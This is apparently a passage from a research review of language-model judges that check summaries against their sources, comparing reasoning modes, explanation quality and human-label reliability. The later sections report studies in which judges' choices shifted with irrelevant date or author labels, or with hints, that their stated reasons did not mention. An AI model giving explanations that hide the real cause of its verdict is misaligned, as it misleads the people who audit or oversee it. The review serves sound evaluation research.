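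The biggest lead for o3-mini-high over GPT-4o, 84.0% to 79.5%, came on FaithBench with FaithJudge, which gives the judge human annotations of other summaries of the same article. With it, o3-mini-high correctly classified 322 of the 396 inconsistent summaries and 176 of the 203 consistent ones. Trained reasoning may be especially useful when the judge has annotations to compare with the summary. However, FaithBench may be unusually hard for GPT-4o, because its articles were selected partly using GPT-4o's verdicts but not o3-mini's.

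The deficit on TofuEval may not be general either. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both models on claims about the council meetings, and o3-mini scored 78.3 to GPT-4o's 76.9. The prompts may explain the reversal. Checking single claims doesn't, because o3-mini-high was also 6 points behind when the leaderboard study split summaries into claims. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in other ways too.

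### The same model with reasoning on and off

Si and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in both modes on twelve datasets. Each item asked whether a document supported a claim, and some of the claims came from summaries. Reasoning raised the score on all twelve. These are the datasets that contain summaries:

| Dataset | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN and Daily Mail | 75.5 | 86.8 | +11.3 |
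| AggreFact, XSum | 65.5 | 76.8 | +11.3 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 65.5 | 83.5 | +18.0 |
| TofuEval, council meetings | 82.9 | 91.4 | +8.5 |
| RAGTruth (also contains other texts) | 80.8 | 85.9 | +5.1 |

These results are better evidence that reasoning helps than the o3-mini comparison because the underlying model stays the same. Still, reasoning models do not always beat ordinary ones. In the same test, the ordinary model GPT-4.1 averaged 83.0, just above the 82.1 of o3, OpenAI's larger reasoning model.

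Qwen3 models also improved with reasoning on a harder task, marking the exact words that the source doesn't support. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, scored this with an F1 computed over characters:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the characters marked by the judge that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the characters marked by annotators that the judge also marked. In the invented summary "The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday and will reopen on Tuesday," the error is the seven letters of "Tuesday". A judge that marks "will reopen on Tuesday" has a recall of 100% but a precision of 7/22, or 32%, and an F1 of 48%.

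On RAGTruth summaries, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 47.0% and the ordinary version 43.4%. The two versions of the 30-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% and 35.1%. Most of the gain came from finding more of the unsupported text. A model can also flag too much. GPT-5 found 68.4% of the unsupported text, but its precision was 24.9%, so its F1 of 36.5% was below GPT-4o-mini's 38.4%. Some of GPT-5's extra marks may be whole clauses flagged for one wrong word, as in the example.

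*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also reports that, with reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models located false passages more accurately and gave fewer "uncertain" verdicts. Its tests depend on the model's world knowledge as well as on supplied text, so they are weaker evidence about whether reasoning helps models check a summary against its source.

### Ratings of consistency

Results for ratings are more mixed. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, tested models on SummEval with G-Eval's prompts. The table shows how well each reasoning model and its nearest non-reasoning counterpart agree with human ratings of consistency, measured by Kendall correlation. The "R1" versions of Qwen and Llama are smaller models trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

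| Ordinary model | Correlation | Reasoning model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.331 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.449 | R1 Qwen 32B | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.293 | R1 Llama 70B | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.312 | R1 Llama 8B | 0.251 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.430 | o3-mini-high | 0.242 |

DeepSeek-R1 did better than V3 only on consistency, and did worse on coherence, relevance and fluency. This seems reasonable, since checking facts takes more reasoning than judging whether a sentence reads well. But the other pairs don't show a dependable advantage even for consistency. Larionov and colleagues also guessed at the OpenAI pairing, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of the two models.

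R1's lead over V3 may also be inflated, because tied scores can raise the Kendall correlation on SummEval and R1 may have given more of them.

### Does more effort help?

Larionov and colleagues ran o3-mini at three reasoning-effort settings. Its correlation for consistency was 0.237 at low effort, 0.235 at medium and 0.242 at high. Effort mattered more when the same model judged English-to-German translations, where the Pearson correlation rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.577 at high.

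A 2026 test of a newer model also found little benefit for factuality. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report data less faithfully when the data seem false to them. Their main judge rated sentences based on false data only 0.05 points lower, on a 1-to-5 scale, than sentences based on true data.

To choose that judge, they compared several models with human ratings. The texts were one or a few sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, which models had written from short data records, such as a battle, the label "date" and a year, so they were not summaries. Omissions and use of the wrong language also lowered the ratings, which therefore covered more than factual consistency.

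The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort settings. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

| | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Same rating as the human | Kappa, 108 held-out items | Same rating as the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 0.744 | 66.7% | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Low effort | 0.700 | 65.4% | 0.750 | 71.3% |

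High effort matched the human rating on about seven more of the 540 tuning items and about two fewer of the 108 held-out ones. When the researchers reran two other judges with an unchanged prompt, kappa changed by about 0.02. The 0.044 gap in kappa on the tuning items is larger, but reruns don't show how much kappa would vary with a different sample of items, and the gap reversed on the held-out items. The data therefore don't establish a real difference.

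Low and high effort gave the same rating on 87.8% of the tuning items, although high effort used about 140 reasoning tokens per item, compared with 66 at low effort. Both amounts are small, so the experiment provides little evidence about very long reasoning. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the effort setting. Claude Opus 5 at low effort had the highest kappa on both sets, 0.776 and 0.755.

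### Why tests on chatbot answers look better for reasoning

General judging studies often favour reasoning more clearly. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models pick the better of two chatbot answers from RewardBench. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model gained about 10.5 points in average accuracy and used up to 2.5 times the computation. Most of the gain came from two of the four categories, reasoning problems (77.1% to 96.1%) and difficult chat comparisons (60.1% to 78.8%). Accuracy on ordinary chat rose only from 95.1% to 96.1%.

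A judge trained to reason can solve a reasoning problem and see which answer matches, which is the kind of work its training rewards. Most summaries can't be judged this way. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and on safety even with reasoning, so reasoning can't make up for a judge being too weak for the task.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also used pairs of chatbot answers, but measured how consistent each judge's preferences were. A judge scored lower if its preference changed when the answers swapped places, or if its preferences contradicted each other. Telling judges to give a verdict without a rationale made most of them less consistent. When the two answers were similar in quality, Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while some stronger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed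 about as consistent or improved slightly.

That experiment changed the prompt, so it is better evidence about written explanations than about trained reasoning. The researchers did find that gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent at higher effort settings. But greater consistency doesn't imply greater accuracy, since a judge that passed every summary would be perfectly consistent.

### When false alarms must be rare

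Reasoning can raise a judge's accuracy and still make it less useful to someone who can tolerate very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on answers paired with source passages, mostly from question-answering tasks. They flagged an answer when the model's probability for the verdict "unfaithful" exceeded a threshold, which they set high enough to flag no more than 1% of the faithful answers.

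Reasoning generally improved accuracy at the ordinary threshold, but when false alarms were limited to 1% of faithful texts, the models usually caught more errors without reasoning. When Lynx, a detector with 8 billion parameters, reasoned first, it caught 75.6% of the unfaithful texts in RAGTruth and wrongly flagged 12.2% of the faithful ones. Under the 1% limit, it caught only 6.9% of the unfaithful texts.

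The cause is the same narrowing that affects ratings. As a model reasoned its way to a false alarm, the probability it gave to "unfaithful" rose towards 1, so a higher threshold could no longer separate false alarms from correct flags. There were exceptions, such as questions about Covid, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the errors at the strict threshold with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging its probabilities from both modes raised this to 79.2%, and on the other datasets the average did at least about as well as the better mode. Averaging is a sensible option when it is practical to run the judge twice.

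### Detectors trained to reason about sources

Developers can also reward a model for checking sources correctly. Si and colleagues did this with FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on reasoning and explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, after removing examples with wrong verdicts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for the right verdict, the right format and an explanation that led a weaker model to the right verdict. FaithLens outscored GPT-5.2 and o3 across the twelve datasets, but it had also trained on thousands of labelled claims, so its lead can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

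The SOPO experiments come closer to separating the two. Dong and colleagues started with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and trained it on RAGTruth, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning. When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and GRPO gets no training signal. SOPO therefore adds a larger model, used only during training, that reads a failed attempt and writes a guiding question without revealing the answer.

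| Detector, tested on RAGTruth summaries | F1 for marking the words | F1 for whole summaries | Inconsistent summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples only | 52.3% | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 53.2% | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| Then SOPO instead | 55.7% | 71.9% | 64.7% |

Reinforcement learning made the detector better at marking unsupported words but worse at finding summaries that contained them. With SOPO, 81.0% of the summaries it flagged were inconsistent, up from 76.3%, but it missed more inconsistent summaries. Training rewarded it for marking the right words, so a developer who wants yes-or-no verdicts should probably reward correct verdicts directly.

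All three versions beat GPT-5 and o3 at marking the erroneous words in these summaries. But the three had been trained on RAGTruth, where they could learn how its annotators decide where an error starts and ends, while the larger models had only a prompt.

### Which items repay the extra reasoning?

The DeepSeek results suggest that reasoning helps most on claims that are hard for the judge without it. Reasoning added 11.3 and 18.0 points on the two datasets where the judge otherwise scored only 65.5, but just 0.1 and 1.1 points on the two where it already scored 87.9 and 91.0. Part of this difference is unavoidable because high scores have less room to rise. The number of inference steps doesn't seem to explain the rest, since the gain was only 3.3 points on HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

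In summaries, reasoning is therefore most likely to help with freely worded sentences and small distortions of a conversation, such as an interviewee's opinion presented as fact. A sentence copied almost unchanged from the article probably needs little reasoning to check. For models that already reason, there is no good evidence yet that a higher effort setting improves factuality judgments enough to justify the extra cost.

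More reasoning also helps little when the judge doesn't know which rule to apply. In the RewardBench tests, Qwen3-4B scored 95.3% on safety with written criteria and no reasoning, but 87.7% with reasoning and no criteria. Summaries with true but unsupported additions pose a similar problem. FaithBench has 84 that annotators labelled "benign", and o3-mini-high, even with FaithJudge's annotations, passed 50 and rejected 34. Specifying in the prompt whether such additions are acceptable would probably help more here than a longer chain of thought.

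## Are the judge's explanations correct, and do they show how it decided?

A judge can reach the right verdict but explain it wrongly. In 2023, only three of sixteen models correctly described the error in a flawed summary sentence more than half the time. Later models do better, but on a harder benchmark the best of more than 20 models caught and correctly explained only about half of the errors. Even a correct explanation may not show how the judge reached its verdict. When researchers attached irrelevant labels to texts, many judges changed their choices but rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations.

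Suppose a judge rejects the summary "The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday and will reopen on Tuesday" and explains that the article gives Wednesday as the reopening day. Anyone with the article can confirm that this explanation is correct. But the judge might have rejected the summary for some other reason, such as its length, and identified the wrong day only when writing the explanation. Reading the explanation can't rule this out, so researchers have to change something in the prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

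### The hand check of 2023

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban and colleagues had annotators read more than 3,600 explanations by sixteen models. The explanations concerned the FactCC sentences with known errors that the team had also used to compare prompts, and only cases where the model had rightly answered "inconsistent". The annotators did not know which model had written what. They used five categories, shown here with explanations of a summary that called the television judge Mary Berry "he":

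| Category | What the explanation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | Describes a real error and adds nothing wrong | GPT-4 pointed out "he" instead of "she" |
| Partially correct | Describes a real error but adds a mistaken or irrelevant point | Claude 1.3 noticed "he" but also objected to Berry's loyalty to the BBC, which the article mentions |
| No explanation | Gives only the verdict | An early GPT-3 model answered "No" |
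| Unrelated | Deals with something other than consistency | LLaMA 13B quoted a line about the show's move to Channel 4 |
| Incorrect | Fails to identify a real error | Alpaca 13B claimed that the article did not mention Berry's departure |

Nine of the sixteen models gave entirely correct explanations less than 10% of the time, and only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard did so more than half the time. More than one person labelled about 200 of the explanations, and agreement between labellers on these, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72.

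GPT-3.5's balanced accuracy was 5 to 10 points higher than Claude 1.3's, according to Laban and colleagues, but it gave only about half as many correct explanations. They conclude that a model can have high accuracy but be right for the wrong reasons. The contrast is slightly weaker than these figures suggest, because GPT-3.5's lead came from the correct sentences, which count toward balanced accuracy but whose explanations nobody checked. Averaged over all prompts, GPT-3.5 accepted 87% of the correct sentences and Claude accepted 72%, while GPT-3.5 caught 78% of the errors and Claude caught about 84%. That 6-point difference in catching errors is still too small to account for Claude giving twice as many correct explanations.

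A verdict is easier to get right than an explanation, because a guess is right half the time, while an explanation has to identify the specific error. A related experiment suggests that models are better at detecting errors than at identifying them. Laban and colleagues told each model to flag one type of error, such as a wrong date, and to ignore the other four. Each type made up a fifth of the flawed sentences, so a model that flagged every flawed sentence would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4 found 88% to 100% of the target errors, but only 20% to 31% of the sentences it flagged contained them. It may have flagged some of the other errors because it didn't follow an unusual instruction, since it could explain most of the errors when asked to.

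A false explanation does more harm than a missing one, because readers may believe it. MPT-7B-Chat and text-davinci-003 gave correct explanations at similar rates (21% and 24%). When they failed, text-davinci-003 was much more likely to give no explanation, while MPT-7B-Chat tended to write a plausible but false one.

### Errors that language models made themselves

The FactCC errors are artificial, and many consist of a single swapped word. For TofuEval, Tang and colleagues checked explanations of real errors in summaries of interviews and council meetings. They took 20 explanations from each of six models, all for main-topic sentences that both the model and a linguist had rejected. Three of the researchers decided whether each explanation matched the one the linguist had written.

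GPT-4's explanations were correct in 80% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 50%, and those of the four open models in 40% to 60%. With so few cases, GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. The three researchers agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.65.

Comparing a judge's explanation with a single human explanation could penalize a judge that found a different but real error. This was probably rare here, because when two linguists rejected the same sentence, their explanations meant the same thing more than 95% of the time.

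The 80% also leaves out the many errors that GPT-4 missed, for which there was no explanation to check.

### Scores for newer models

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, used a single score to measure both catching an error and explaining it. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus replace a short passage in a good summary with a false one and explain the change. They removed edits that were easy to spot because they only changed a date or number or swapped a word for its opposite. This left 2,121 inconsistent summaries, to which they added 2,120 consistent ones.

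An explanation scored 1 if it was entirely correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The joint score gives no credit for an error the judge missed, so it equals

joint score = share of errors caught × average explanation score for those errors

For Claude 3 Opus, this is 0.67 × 0.733, or 0.49. The last column comes from a separate test in which the prompt stated that the summary was inconsistent and the model only had to explain why.

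| Model | Errors caught | Explanation score for caught errors | Joint score | Explanation score when told of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.491 | 0.684 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.728 | 0.665 | 0.484 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4o | 0.725 | 0.629 | 0.456 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.581 | 0.714 | 0.415 | 0.711 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.431 | 0.893 | 0.386 | 0.651 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.872 | 0.309 | 0.270 | 0.478 |

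Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest explanation score, probably because it flagged only the clearest 43% of the errors. When it had to explain all of them, its score fell to 0.651. That is still well above its joint score of 0.386, so it could find many of the errors it had missed once it was told the summaries contained errors. Llama 3.1 8B caught the most errors in this table, but its accuracy on the whole benchmark was only 54%. It rejected most summaries, good or bad, and its poor explanations suggest that it often couldn't identify what was wrong.

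Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo may have had an advantage because they wrote the edits and the reference explanations. All of these models are more than a year and a half old, so current ones may well do better.

Thorat and colleagues examined 350 explanations that were wrong or only partly right. Of these, 45.4% placed the error in an unrelated part of the summary or document. Another 28.9% described the real error, and so would still have led a reader to it, but added something irrelevant. A further 15.4% cited omissions, and 10.3% were too vague or incomplete to explain the error.

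### Can another model grade the explanations?

GPT-4o graded the explanations to produce the scores above, with the reference explanation in its prompt. Its grades correlated with those of human annotators at 0.83. When it saw the document, the edited summary and the explanation being graded, but no reference, the correlation fell to 0.60. Without a reference, the grader has to find the error itself, which is the same task that is hard for the judges.

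*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives a more recent warning, though it studied explanations of denied requests, not summaries. Three language models rated whether the reasons in each explanation were true, and they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly distinguished helpful explanations, which told people what to change, from unhelpful ones. The chance that a helpful explanation got a higher rating than an unhelpful one was only 56% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. One of the models reached about 96% when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. For summaries, it may likewise be safer to ask a grader "Does the article give a different reopening day?" than "Is this explanation correct?"

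### Training a detector to explain

Explanations can also serve as training data. *SummaCoz* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) started with 1,323 inconsistent summaries. Llama 2 was told that each summary was inconsistent and drafted an explanation, which six of the researchers corrected. GPT-4 then wrote a separate explanation, and GPT-3.5 compared the two. The researchers kept a summary only if GPT-4's explanation covered every step of the corrected one. Only 755 (57%) passed, even though GPT-4 had also been told that every summary contained an error.

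The researchers then trained two versions of each of several detectors, one to give only a verdict and the other to give the verdict first and then, if the summary was inconsistent, an explanation. The table shows their average balanced accuracy on five older datasets and their balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's summaries by newer language models.

| Detector | Older datasets, verdict only | Older datasets, with explanations | RAGTruth, verdict only | RAGTruth, with explanations |
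|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 0.8B | 79.4% | 79.6% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Flan-T5, 3B | 78.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 60.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | 79.2% | 81.1% | 56.0% | 61.9% |
| Flan-T5, 11B | 81.1% | 82.0% | 65.3% | 71.0% |

Since the model gives its verdict before its explanation, the gain must come from training it to produce explanations. This training probably made the model more sensitive to the details that distinguish a bad summary from its source. The smallest detector got worse on RAGTruth, perhaps because it was too small to learn the harder task.

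The largest detector correctly flagged 99 of the inconsistent RAGTruth summaries, or 48.5%. Two annotators rated its explanations for those 99 and found about 78% at least partly correct. The detector therefore flagged the summary and gave an at least partly correct explanation for only about 38% of the inconsistent summaries.

### The Italian electoral bill

An explanation that follows a verdict may defend it with evidence that doesn't fully support it. In Luo and colleagues' example from the first section, the summary claims that Matteo Renzi, then Italy's prime minister, had won "the latest stage" of a parliamentary vote. After calling the summary consistent, ChatGPT wrote that the lower house had given final approval to the electoral bill by 334 votes to 61, "which means" that Renzi had won the latest stage. The vote shows that the bill passed the lower house, but not that this was one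 stage of several, which ChatGPT never discussed.

The researchers treat the summary as inconsistent because they read the article as saying that the bill was held up until both houses approved it, which is doubtful. The article describes the lower house's approval as final. Its sentence about hold-ups concerns Italian legislation in general, and seems to explain Renzi's plan to abolish the Senate, which is mentioned just before. Nothing in the passage they print indicates that this bill was held up.

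A strict reader might still reject the summary because "latest stage" suggests that more stages will follow, though a more relaxed reader would accept it as a loose description of a parliamentary victory. ChatGPT's verdict may therefore have been right, so the example is weak evidence that the model reasoned incorrectly.

### Do the stated reasons include the real cause?

Researchers can test whether an explanation reports what produced a verdict by changing something that should not affect the verdict. If swapping the labels on two texts reverses the verdict while the texts stay the same, the labels caused the change. An explanation that mentions only clarity and accuracy has left out that cause.

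In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts, not summaries. They labelled one text in each pair as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. Each judge had to pick the better text and give a short reason. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the swap moved the judge's choices towards the "new" text, and how often the reasons mentioned the date.

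| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Reasons mentioning date | Creative texts: shift | Reasons mentioning date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

A sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the date. A date can be relevant to a factual answer, because an explanation from 1950 could be out of date. This hardly applies to fiction, where the judges almost never mentioned the labels. Labels for the supposed author, such as "human" or "LLM", had smaller effects, and the judges mentioned them in their reasons at most 2% of the time. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also found shifts from both kinds of label and no mention of them in the justifications.

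Anyone who audited these judges by reading their reasons would have missed most of the bias. The judges gave their reasons after choosing and kept them short, which makes it easy to leave out a factor.

### An experiment with summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports a similar test on summaries, with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. The judges picked the better of two summaries overall, so the results concern preferences, not verdicts on factual consistency. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two annotators compared 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

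The study describes a reliable judge with a simple condition. If X stands for the texts and C for the labels, then

P(verdict | X, C) = P(verdict | X)

Once the texts are fixed, the labels should not change the probability of any verdict. The researchers varied C in five ways: no labels, correct labels ("LLM" for the first summary and "TradML", an older method, for the second), swapped labels, uninformative badges, and swapped labels followed by a reveal of the correct ones. In the controlled pairs, even the "correct" labels were false for the second summary, since a language model had written both.

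This is how often each judge picked the first summary in 1,000 comparisons with an ordinary prompt:

| Judge | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Uninformative badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral, 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

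Adding labels clearly changed the judges' choices. But swapping the labels didn't move most choices to the second summary, as it should have if the judges preferred whichever summary was labelled "LLM". The presence of labels may have pushed the judges towards the first summary, whatever the labels were. When the two summaries were identical but had different labels, the judges called a tie at least 97.6% of the time. The study is good evidence that irrelevant additions can change small judges' choices, but not that the content of the labels influenced those choices.

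Tapwal and colleagues' evidence on explanations is harder to interpret. They report that explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, distances that large would mean that the numerical representations of the two explanations point in broadly opposite directions. That would be odd for two comments on the same pair of summaries, so the figure may measure something else, such as the share of explanations that changed.

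They also tested a remedy in which the judge first writes notes with quotations from the texts, then scores the summaries using only those notes. With this prompt, judges called a tie in more than 81% of comparisons under every labelling, and changed their verdict after the labels were corrected in only 5% to 22% of cases, compared with 76% to 85% for the ordinary prompt. This is promising, but the summaries really were almost equal, so a judge that called everything a tie would look just as resistant to labels.

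A prompt that listed criteria such as accuracy and fluency gave much less protection. The researchers describe it as making the judge reason before deciding, but their published prompt has the judge give its verdict before its explanation.

### Reasoning that comes before the verdict

A judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict can use that reasoning, but it may not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) breaks the question of whether it does into three conditions. In these conditions, P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer, which for a factuality judge would be the verdict.

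- Sufficiency: the chain settles the answer, so little uncertainty remains once one has read it. In symbols, H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: the chain contains everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, so the prompt adds almost no further information about it. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

Suppose a judge writes that a summary gives an opening year and the article doesn't, then answers "inconsistent". This reasoning is sufficient to support the answer. It is incomplete if a label on the summary also influenced the judge, and unnecessary if the judge would have given the same answer after any other reasoning. An explanation written after the verdict can't have affected it, so it is always unnecessary in this sense, even if it is accurate.

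Jia and colleagues gave two reasoning models hard multiple-choice science questions, added a hint to some of the prompts, and examined only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so in 54.3%. Trained reasoning therefore often reveals what changed an answer, but how often depends on the model.

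These models were not judging summaries, and a hint that supplies an answer is easier to mention than a slight preference for one style of writing. The conditions are also hard to measure directly. One measure of necessity, based on how far the answer shifts when the model can't see its chain of thought, ranked the two models in the opposite order from how often they acknowledged hints.

### What a human checker can do with an explanation

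A wrong explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is wrong. A judge might reject the Eiffel Tower summary with the Tuesday reopening but give the false explanation that the article never mentions Monday. The summary is still inconsistent with the article. In the *SummaCoz* test, the explanations for about 22 of the 99 correctly rejected summaries missed the real error. A checker who approved a summary whenever its explanation was false would have let those bad summaries through. It is safer to check the rest of the summary.

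A correct explanation is useful even if the judge came up with it after deciding, because a person can check it against the article and the summary. If the judge writes that the article has Wednesday where the summary has Tuesday, the checker can settle the matter by looking up one sentence. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations even exposed mistakes in human labels.

Explanations can also make false alarms easy to dismiss. One detector trained by Luo, Fan and colleagues rejected a summary about an Alaska Airlines flight, explaining that the article did not mention the plane's return to the airport. The article quotes the pilot telling air traffic control, "we're going to come back around". If the explanation gives the detector's only reason for rejecting the summary, someone who reads that line can overrule the detector without checking anything else.

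Explanations help a checker much less when the judge passes a summary than when it rejects one. One unsupported statement is enough to justify a rejection, but the checker would still have to compare the whole summary with the source to confirm a pass, because no single quotation can show that every statement is supported. A convincing explanation of one verdict also doesn't show how far to trust the next, since the judge may have relied on something the explanation left out.

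## How reliable are the human labels?

Human labels contain enough errors to change how good a judge appears. A 2023 audit suggested that at least 6% of the items in AggreFact had the wrong label. In another study, careful annotators missed the errors in 25 of 60 flawed short-story summaries. Annotators also seem to pass many mostly correct summaries that the strict rule would reject. When annotators see a model's objections, they find more errors, but they also accept some objections that are wrong.

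### Why people miss errors

To approve a summary as factual, an annotator has to read the whole source and remember much of it. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used GPT and Claude models to write 96 summaries of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit. The stories average 767 words and the summaries 139, so checking them is a fairly small job by the standards of real documents.

Errors in the summaries can be tiny. One summary says a gay man turns down the main character and calls her a Karen, but in the story one man turns her down and his husband calls her a Karen. Another summary describes a stray terrier named Tomorrow, but the dog only believes that this is its name, because a girl keeps telling it "I'll see you tomorrow." The researchers counted this as an error, though a reader who accepts the dog's point of view might not.

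*FaithBench* labels such borderline cases "questionable", meaning that people may reasonably differ over whether the content is unsupported. Including these cases lowered Krippendorff's alpha between its annotators from 0.75 to 0.58. In a pilot run, the annotators also struggled with many of the sports reports because they didn't know European sports terms.

### Crowd workers and experts

Human labels depend heavily on who does the checking. Subbiah and colleagues first recruited four people from each of two platforms, and counted a summary as consistent if at least three of the four passed it. By this count, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, passed 97% of the summaries. Freelancers from Upwork passed 64%, and the researchers themselves passed 45%.

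In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) also got poor results from Mechanical Turk. They had three workers label each of 400 items from four datasets, one of them made up of summaries. The workers' agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07. Two of the researchers labelled a harder selection of 222 items, and their kappa was 0.49 when they worked alone and 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements. The crowd workers had only minimal qualifications, and trained ones might do better.

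Experts also disagree about which summaries are accurate. The three researchers who labelled the story summaries were unanimous on only 46% of them before discussion, while three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time. Discussion lets one person point out an error that the others missed, but it also lets a confident person sway the others. High agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than high agreement between people who worked alone.

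### Two audits of existing labels

GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of only 73.6% on AggreFact, and Laban and colleagues checked whether some of its apparent mistakes were really mistakes in the labels. They took the 101 summaries that GPT-4 had called inconsistent and the dataset called consistent, and had an annotator assess GPT-4's explanation for each. In 80 cases, the explanation described a real error in the summary, though some of these explanations also included a wrong or irrelevant point. Laban and colleagues conclude that at least 6% of the items in AggreFact have the wrong label. (The introduction to their paper puts it at over 7%.)

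The audit covered only summaries GPT-4 had objected to, so it could not find flawed summaries that both GPT-4 and the original annotators had passed, or sound summaries labeled "inconsistent". The true error rate may therefore be well above 6%. On the other hand, the annotator read GPT-4's objections before deciding and may have accepted some that were plausible but wrong, which would make the 6% too high. Correcting only these labels would also overstate GPT-4's accuracy, because every correction turns one of its apparent mistakes into a right answer.

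Nahum and colleagues had an ensemble of four language models relabel 160 of the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues. The models disagreed with the original label on 39.4% of them. Two researchers then judged those summaries without seeing either label, and found the original wrong on 27 of the 160 summaries (16.9%). Allowing for sampling error, Nahum and colleagues estimate that at least 11.6% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong.

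In the other 36 disputes, the original label was right and the models were wrong, so a disagreement with a model is only a reason to recheck the label. Annotators had labeled only about 17 of the 160 summaries "consistent", so at least ten of the 27 wrong labels must be "inconsistent" labels on summaries that were in fact consistent. The AggreFact audit could not have found errors of this kind.

Across all four datasets, the corrections raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. The best trained checker stayed at 87%, while another fell from second to eighth place among nine models. Part of GPT-4's gain comes from how the labels were rechecked. The researchers rechecked only items where the ensemble, which included GPT-4, had disagreed with the label, so mistakes GPT-4 shared with the original annotators remained in the corrected labels.

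### Three procedures for the same summaries

After the first comparison of platforms, Subbiah and colleagues labelled their 96 story summaries in three more careful ways:

- Three Upwork freelancers checked each summary sentence by sentence and explained every rejection. A summary counted as inconsistent if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers each judged the summary as a whole, then discussed their differences until they agreed.
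- Three other freelancers read a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4, wrote whether they agreed with each one, and then judged the summary as a whole.

The first group of freelancers agreed closely with one another on the sentence-by-sentence labels (Fleiss' kappa 0.85), but their labels agreed much less with those from other sources. Cohen's kappa was 0.36 with the researchers' labels and 0.20 with labels made with GPT-4's help. Much of the disagreement came from real errors that one group had caught and another had missed. The researchers found errors in 19 summaries that the freelancers had passed, and passed 11 in which the freelancers had found errors.

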